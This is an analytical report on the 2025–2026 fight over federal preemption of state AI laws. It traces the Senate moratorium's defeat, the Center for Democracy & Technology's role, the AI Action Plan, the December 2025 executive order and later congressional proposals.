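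In the letter, the signatories still called the provision "total immunity" and wrote that it blocked enforcement of all state and local AI legislation, although the Senate text now nominally left states a choice. They also argued that preemption would contradict a Trump administration memo on "high impact" AI, but that memo covers federal agencies' use of AI and does not directly conflict with a limit on state regulation of companies.

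### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most prominent Republican critic in the Senate. Her state's ELVIS Act protects recording artists against AI imitations of their voices, and she had long worked on children's online safety. On June 18 she joined Cantwell and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee in an online discussion of the moratorium's dangers.

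On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a new version. It cut the pause to five years, kept the broadband condition and named several kinds of state law it was meant to spare, including those on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of a person's name, image or voice. Blackburn agreed partly because she thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act get through Cruz's committee, according to Politico reporting cited in *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

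| Version | Length | How it would bind states | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 22 | 10 years | Direct ban | Exempted criminal penalties |
| Cruz, June 5 | 10 years | Ban linked to BEAD | Dropped the criminal exemption |
| "Temporary pause", June 25 | 10 years | Condition on BEAD money, with $500 million added | New power to withdraw BEAD grants |
| Blackburn–Cruz, June 29 | 5 years | Condition on BEAD money | Named exemptions with a "burden" test |

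That night LawAI published *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a second commentary under that title, which found that the new exemptions probably would not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The moratorium text listed those laws as examples of generally applicable law but exempted them only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies.

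The burden test could also be read as applying only to the last item on the list, the common law made by courts. Arnold and Bullock thought this reading unlikely because a comma separated the test from the whole list. This reading would also make little sense, since the common law is so general that it rarely singles out AI.

The R Street Institute, where Adam Thierer had first proposed a moratorium, defended the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, which treated the named laws as clarifications of an exemption that already covered consumer protection, civil rights and much else. But the earlier text had exempted generally applicable laws without a burden test, so the deal narrowed the exemption for some of those laws.

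CDT criticized the same clause. According to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, it warned that the burden test might bring a flood of lawsuits and create a different kind of patchwork among the states. This was a good answer to the supporters' main argument, because companies would have gone to court state by state to find out which laws survived, and a five-year pause might have ended before they knew.

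### The vote on July 1

The deal lasted about a day. On Monday, June 30, advocacy groups passed LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, spent the day attacking the moratorium as "AI amnesty" on Bannon's show. According to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone that morning and announced at about 6 p.m. that she had withdrawn from the deal. She confirmed it at around 8 p.m., saying that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

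An hour later Blackburn filed an amendment with Cantwell, who had already proposed one with Ed Markey of Massachusetts. The operative text of the Blackburn and Cantwell amendment, "Strike section 40012", removed both the pause and the new $500 million. Susan Collins of Maine then signed on.

Blackburn's change of mind probably decided the outcome. The Democratic caucus had 47 votes, and three other Republicans, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, had publicly opposed the moratorium. If only those 50 senators had voted to remove it, the vote would have been tied and the amendment would have failed. Blackburn's support brought the likely total to 51, and Collins's brought it to 52.

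Supporters still hoped President Trump would save the provision. Cruz said on the Senate floor that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and there were rumors of a public statement at 1 a.m. Davis says he had urged Trump's team to keep the president out of it. No statement came. At about 4:30 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to adopt the amendment. Cruz voted for it after blaming "outside interests" for the collapse of the deal.

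Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote against the amendment. His vote may not have reflected his views on AI, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that Tillis was voting against all amendments on principle. The Senate passed the larger bill later that day, 51 to 50.

### What defeated the moratorium

CDT's president, Givens, called the 99–1 vote a "resounding rebuke" and said it showed how unpopular unregulated AI was with voters and legislators in both parties (quoted in Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*).

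The 99–1 margin is poor evidence that almost all senators opposed a ban on state AI laws. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, said the final tally was not a real vote but a way to save face, and Mowshowitz, who opposed the moratorium, saw no reason to doubt him. Once the provision was clearly going to lose, a Republican senator gained nothing by voting to keep it. In a November 2025 report, the Center for American Progress, which also opposed the moratorium, similarly wrote that it had failed because of how its drafters shaped it to fit the reconciliation rules, and that its failure did not mean almost all senators opposed such a ban. The think tank had good reason to celebrate the 99 votes, so its caution deserves some weight.

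Its explanation is incomplete. The broadband condition did hurt the moratorium. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported that tying the moratorium to BEAD "backfired" when groups warned that the full $42 billion was at risk. But Blackburn had been willing to accept the condition. She dropped the deal over its effect on children and artists, and said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act. This was close to CDT's position on preemption, although she wanted different federal laws first.

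Republican votes decided the matter, and other Republicans were the opponents best placed to win them. Seventeen governors, including Tennessee's, signed a letter against the moratorium. They were led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary. Venzke (2025), in a letter urging senators to vote for the Cantwell–Markey amendment, quoted the governors as saying they could not support a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens".

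A bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general had called the moratorium "sweeping and wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent harm from AI, according to the law firm Jones Walker. A group of 260 state lawmakers had also written to Congress on June 3. The opponents included legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. These officials would have lost powers under the moratorium, and senators from their states could not easily dismiss them as lobbyists.

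Despite their letters, the moratorium still seemed to have enough votes on the morning of June 30, according to Nguyen. Accounts differ on what broke the compromise. Republican staffers and conservative tech lobbyists gave Bannon and Davis all the credit, and Davis said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. But much of this account came from the two men themselves, and Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her.

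Transformer gave more credit to LawAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, an AI safety advocacy group. Its account fits Blackburn's objection that evening that the language did not work for the people she wanted to protect. The two explanations are compatible, since LawAI's analysis gave her a reason to leave the deal and Bannon's audience made it safer for a Republican to do so.

AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) put more weight on the longer conservative campaign, which also included the Heritage Foundation. Thierer agreed, telling AP that Republicans' hostility to large technology companies was "the differentiating factor".

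The accounts by Axios, AP, Transformer and Nguyen do not mention CDT, but this does not prove it had no influence, since reporters covering a final night tend to focus on phone calls more than policy papers. Axios counted the more than 100 consumer and children's groups among the forces that overwhelmed the provision, and CDT had signed the coalition letters. Demand Progress (2025) said its campaigns led more than 100,000 people to contact Congress. CDT's warning about lawsuits also matched the flaw that defeated the compromise.

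No public evidence shows that CDT changed a senator's vote. The coalition behind the June 25 letter included Greenpeace, several labor unions and the Center for American Progress's political arm, so it was unlikely to sway many Republicans. Most Democrats would probably have opposed the moratorium anyway. CDT most likely helped supply arguments and keep the opposition broad, while the governors, the conservative activists and Blackburn won the votes.

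In CDT's August newsletter, Hall welcomed the win but called it "ultimately a battle deferred". By then Brett Guthrie, who had released the original House text, had said he would look for another way to pass preemption.

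## The AI Action Plan and later attempts at preemption, July 2025 to December 2026

On July 23, 2025, three weeks after the Senate vote, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which covered regulation, data centers, exports and military AI. It asked federal agencies to discourage some state AI laws without waiting for Congress. CDT had sent the government its recommendations for the plan on March 14, two months before the House text appeared, and made no request about preemption.

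### CDT's requests and the plan's contents

In its comments, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) relied on documents from Trump's first term. Executive Order 13960, from 2020, told federal agencies to protect privacy and civil rights when using AI, to monitor how well their systems perform and to publish lists of their AI uses. CDT asked the administration to keep these principles, which it said both parties and much of industry had since accepted.

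CDT's most detailed requests concerned the government's own use of AI. It wanted agencies to test systems before and after they started using them, and to give people notice and a way to appeal when a high-risk system affects them. It wanted criminal defendants to learn when AI had produced evidence or leads in their cases, and an independent body with access to classified information to oversee AI in national security. CDT also expressed "deep alarm" at reports that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, was using AI to help decide on layoffs and spending cuts.

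For private companies, CDT mostly asked for voluntary standards and enforcement of existing law. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to keep building on its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. It also wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to pursue companies that sell AI unfit for its purpose or deceive customers about what it can do.

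CDT also argued against restricting open models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released a strong one, R1, and CDT thought that if the United States restricted its own open models, businesses would build on foreign ones.

The AI Action Plan included much of what CDT wanted on openness and research, but little of what it wanted on enforcement or on protecting people from the government's own systems (AGORA's plain-text copy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

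| CDT's request in March | The plan in July |
|---|---|
| No restrictions on open models for now | A "supportive environment" for open models |
| Investment in the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data | More private-sector computing for the pilot, and groundwork for a permanent operation |
| Better ways of testing and measuring AI | Guidelines, testbeds and research on evaluations |
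| Continued work on NIST's risk framework, including on discrimination | Removal of the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
| Notice and appeal for people affected by high-risk federal AI | Nothing among the steps for government adoption |
| FTC cases against unfit or deceptive AI | Review of FTC investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation |

The two documents differ most on the FTC. The plan called for a review of every investigation the agency had opened under President Biden, and for changes to final orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". This weakened an argument for the moratorium, because its supporters had cited federal agencies as one of the protections that would remain if states had to stop enforcing their AI laws.

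### Funding decisions and the FCC review

The AI Action Plan said that the federal government should not send AI-related money to states whose "burdensome" AI rules would waste it. Under the plan, the White House budget office was to work with agencies that have some discretion over who receives their AI funding. These agencies were to "consider a state's AI regulatory climate when making funding decisions" and to limit funding where a state's rules might make it less effective.

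Under the other measure, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, was to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934.

Neither measure in the Action Plan would have stopped a state from enforcing its laws, because the plan only gave instructions and recommendations to federal agencies. The House moratorium would have been a federal statute, so a company that Colorado sued under the state's AI law could have cited it in court and probably won, a defense the Action Plan did not provide.

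The funding measure resembled the Senate's broadband condition, but Congress would have written that condition into law. According to a Harvard Law Review essay on a later order with similar language, an agency cannot impose a condition on federal money unless Congress authorizes it, and the condition must relate to the program's purpose and be clear enough for states to make an informed choice. The plan acknowledged these limits with the words "consistent with applicable law". But an agency that is free to choose among applicants could quietly pass over a state whose AI laws it dislikes, and the state might find this hard to prove.

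The FCC review was weaker still, because evaluating a state law does not override it. A valid FCC regulation can, but only on subjects where Congress has given the agency authority. The 1934 act deals with communications and seems unlikely to give the FCC authority over something like Illinois's rules on AI in hiring.

The plan also included an assurance that the federal government should not "interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws", provided that those laws are not "unduly restrictive to innovation". It did not define either phrase. *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) includes a complaint from Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports that nobody could tell which laws would count as burdensome or which federal funds were at risk. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill would have had to guess, which might have discouraged some bills even if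 no agency ever withheld a grant.

### CDT's response to the plan

CDT responded twice on July 23. One response was a letter to President Trump, published by Demand Progress, which CDT signed along with many of the groups behind the spring letters. The signatories wrote before the text was released and objected to the "reported inclusion" of a provision preempting state AI laws. They told Trump that "there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium."

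They had guessed wrong about the provision's form. Much of the letter repeated the earlier ones, including the warning about "total immunity", which did not apply to the published plan because the plan contained no ban on enforcement. Demand Progress nonetheless called the plan a "zombie AI moratorium", though it said in the same statement that it was still reviewing the text.

CDT's own statement, by Samir Jain, was more accurate. Jain wrote that the administration "should not hinder state officials in their efforts to respond" to documented harms from AI, which fits both the funding measure and the FCC review, and he did not call the plan a moratorium. Only one sentence of the statement was about the states. More of it was about speech and standards. Jain said the government should not act as a "Ministry of AI Truth", and he saw no reason to remove real risks from NIST's framework. The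 New York Times quoted the line about the ministry, as CDT noted in its August newsletter.

Jain also praised the plan's promotion of open models, its support for evaluations and its attention to the security of AI systems. CDT had asked for the first two in March. Overall, he called the plan a "missed opportunity" and "highly unbalanced" because it promoted the technology while largely failing to address how it could harm people.

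That verdict is fair for the harms CDT works on most, such as discrimination in hiring or public benefits, but less fair for technical failures and large-scale misuse. The plan called for research into how AI models work internally, a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, and biosecurity measures. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had opposed the moratorium, credited the plan for these. He read it as a plan to increase oversight of AI while avoiding hard rules, though its treatment of state laws worried him too.

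Industry groups were much happier with the plan. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, praised the administration for asking where government could help and otherwise not interfering. He said Europe lacked a serious technology sector because it tended to regulate too quickly. Linda Moore of TechNet, another trade group, welcomed the removal of regulatory barriers and the administration's willingness to develop best practices with companies. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation thought the plan rightly combined infrastructure, lighter regulation and exports to compete with China, but warned that Americans would support it only if they saw results such as better health care and lower energy bills.

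None of the three explained why federal grants should depend on a state's AI laws. The plan's own reason, that bad rules waste federal money, makes sense in some cases. If a grant pays for AI tools in hospitals and a state makes those tools nearly impossible to use, the money does little good. That reason makes much less sense for a state that only requires employers to tell applicants when software has screened them.

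Adam Thierer, who had first proposed a moratorium, supported the plan but did not think it was enough. He warned that a future administration could easily undo much of it and said Congress needed to act. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* added that preemption "must be part of this discussion".

### The dispute over "neutral" AI

Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on the day of the plan's release. The order allows agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful when users ask for facts and that are neutral tools that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

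Jain argued that the order is not itself neutral. He pointed out in *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means* (Oremus, 2025) that it rules out certain left-leaning ideas, including critical race theory and systemic racism, but no right-leaning ones. He also saw a possible First Amendment problem if the government used the order to impose its views on private companies' models. He conceded that the government has some latitude to set standards for products it buys, as long as limits on speech relate to how it will use those products.

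By August 19, CDT had released an analysis of how hard it is to define and measure ideological neutrality in AI. In an email to supporters that day, CDT called the order hypocritical for demanding neutrality while seeking to police what models produce.

Political bias in chatbots is hard to measure. Fabio Motoki of the University of East Anglia told Oremus that GPT-4's answers to political questionnaires had matched those of the average Democrat, but that OpenAI's tools leaned Republican on some subjects, such as American military supremacy. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, gave the example of a chatbot that looks for a middle position on gun control. Its answer might seem liberal to a Texan and conservative to a New Yorker, and would seem radical in France.

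Some supporters of the plan had doubts. R Street Institute's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* called neutrality a worthy goal that does not translate into "concrete, easily enforced public policies". Neil Chilson had also worried about the order, but after reading it he called his concerns "overblown" and expected companies to comply easily. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, whose analysis had helped defeat the Senate compromise, found the text "pretty reasonable" because companies could comply by disclosing the instructions they give their models. The order's effect on speech therefore depended largely on whether agencies settled for disclosure, which would do little damage, or judged individual answers, which would justify Jain's fears.

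### The defense bill, November 2025

In November 2025, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defense policy. The Byrd rule does not apply to the NDAA, so they no longer had to present a limit on state laws as a budget measure. They needed Democratic votes to end debate in the Senate, but many members are reluctant to vote against a defense bill over an unrelated provision.

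On November 19, CDT signed a coalition letter from Demand Progress, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and parents' groups such as Mothers Against Media Addiction also signed, though they had not signed the July letter. The signatories in effect called the attempt sneaky, because Congress would again be deciding the matter inside a bill about something else.

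They also cited polling that 80% of Americans want to maintain rules for AI and data security. As they describe it, the poll shows support for rules in general, not a preference for state rules over federal ones. Elsewhere they corrected the July letter's account of the Trump administration's AI memo, clarifying that the memo covers federal agencies.

The letter ended with a demand for "both meaningful federal protections and the ability of their states to lead". This demand rules out a moratorium and also a federal law that sets good standards but stops states from going further. Alexandra Reeve Givens's remarks in the spring had left room for harmonized rules, so the coalition's demand may be stricter than CDT's own position.

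Congress left preemption out of the defense bill. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) says this prompted the administration to act without waiting for Congress.

### The December 2025 executive order

The administration had already drafted an executive order. The draft leaked on November 20, the day after the coalition's letter, and work on it then apparently paused, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the final version on December 11.

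It went well beyond the Action Plan, as Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, shows in a summary of its provisions:

- The Attorney General was to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and tie BEAD broadband money to a review of each state's AI rules. Other agencies were to review their discretionary grants in a similar way.
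- The FCC was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The FTC was to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers were to draft a federal framework for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The final version exempted some state laws, including those on child safety and on states' own use of AI, but this exemption limited only what the advisers could propose to Congress. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, went further at the signing and said the administration would not push back on children's safety laws. The administration had good reason to leave those laws alone, because Blackburn had withdrawn from the summer compromise partly over such laws.

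LawAI pointed out that an executive order cannot override state law by itself, and that the November draft did not claim to. The order's effect therefore depended on the agencies and the courts, and most legal commentators were skeptical. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported that the order faced "long odds in the courts".

The interstate commerce argument was an obvious weak point because of the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Ross*. The Harvard Law Review essay noted that agencies cannot use lawsuits to preempt state laws where Congress has declined to act.

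The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) concluded that the order's main purpose seemed to be to intimidate states. The Brennan Center had signed the coalition letters and so had a reason to play down the order's legal force, but the corporate law firm Ropes & Gray reached a similar view of the law three months later. Its *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026) called it "far from certain" that the push would succeed.

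Industry groups welcomed the order. Craig Albright of the Business Software Alliance said that a national approach supports trustworthy AI and broader adoption, according to Route Fifty's *Trump AI preemption order likely to face legal challenges* (2025). CDT's coalition had cited the same two goals in arguing for state laws.

Hendrix quotes the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen against the order but not CDT. Searches found no CDT statement on the order, though CDT may have made one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had signed the same coalition letters as CDT, was more visible. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal preemption effort since the order.

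### Proposals in Congress, 2026

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in committee, released a draft AI framework with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The draft was much narrower than the House moratorium. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes it as preempting state laws related to AI development. A law on how employers use AI, such as Illinois's HB 3773, would probably have survived. Colorado's law regulates both developers and the businesses that use their systems, so part of it might have been preempted.

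Unlike the moratorium, the draft also included action at the federal level. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would write existing federal AI programs into law. That answered part of Givens's 2025 objection that Congress would be stopping the states without acting itself. But making existing programs permanent does not necessarily give anyone new protection, and one safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Searches found no CDT statement on the draft.

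By the end of November, Congress was considering a federal "floor", a set of minimum standards that states could exceed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group led by Matt Schruers, still wanted a single national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that technology companies had by then lost the preemption fight in the Senate and in Connecticut. Congress had not settled the matter by early December, when Schruers debated preemption with EPIC's Alan Butler and Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia on a panel that Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.
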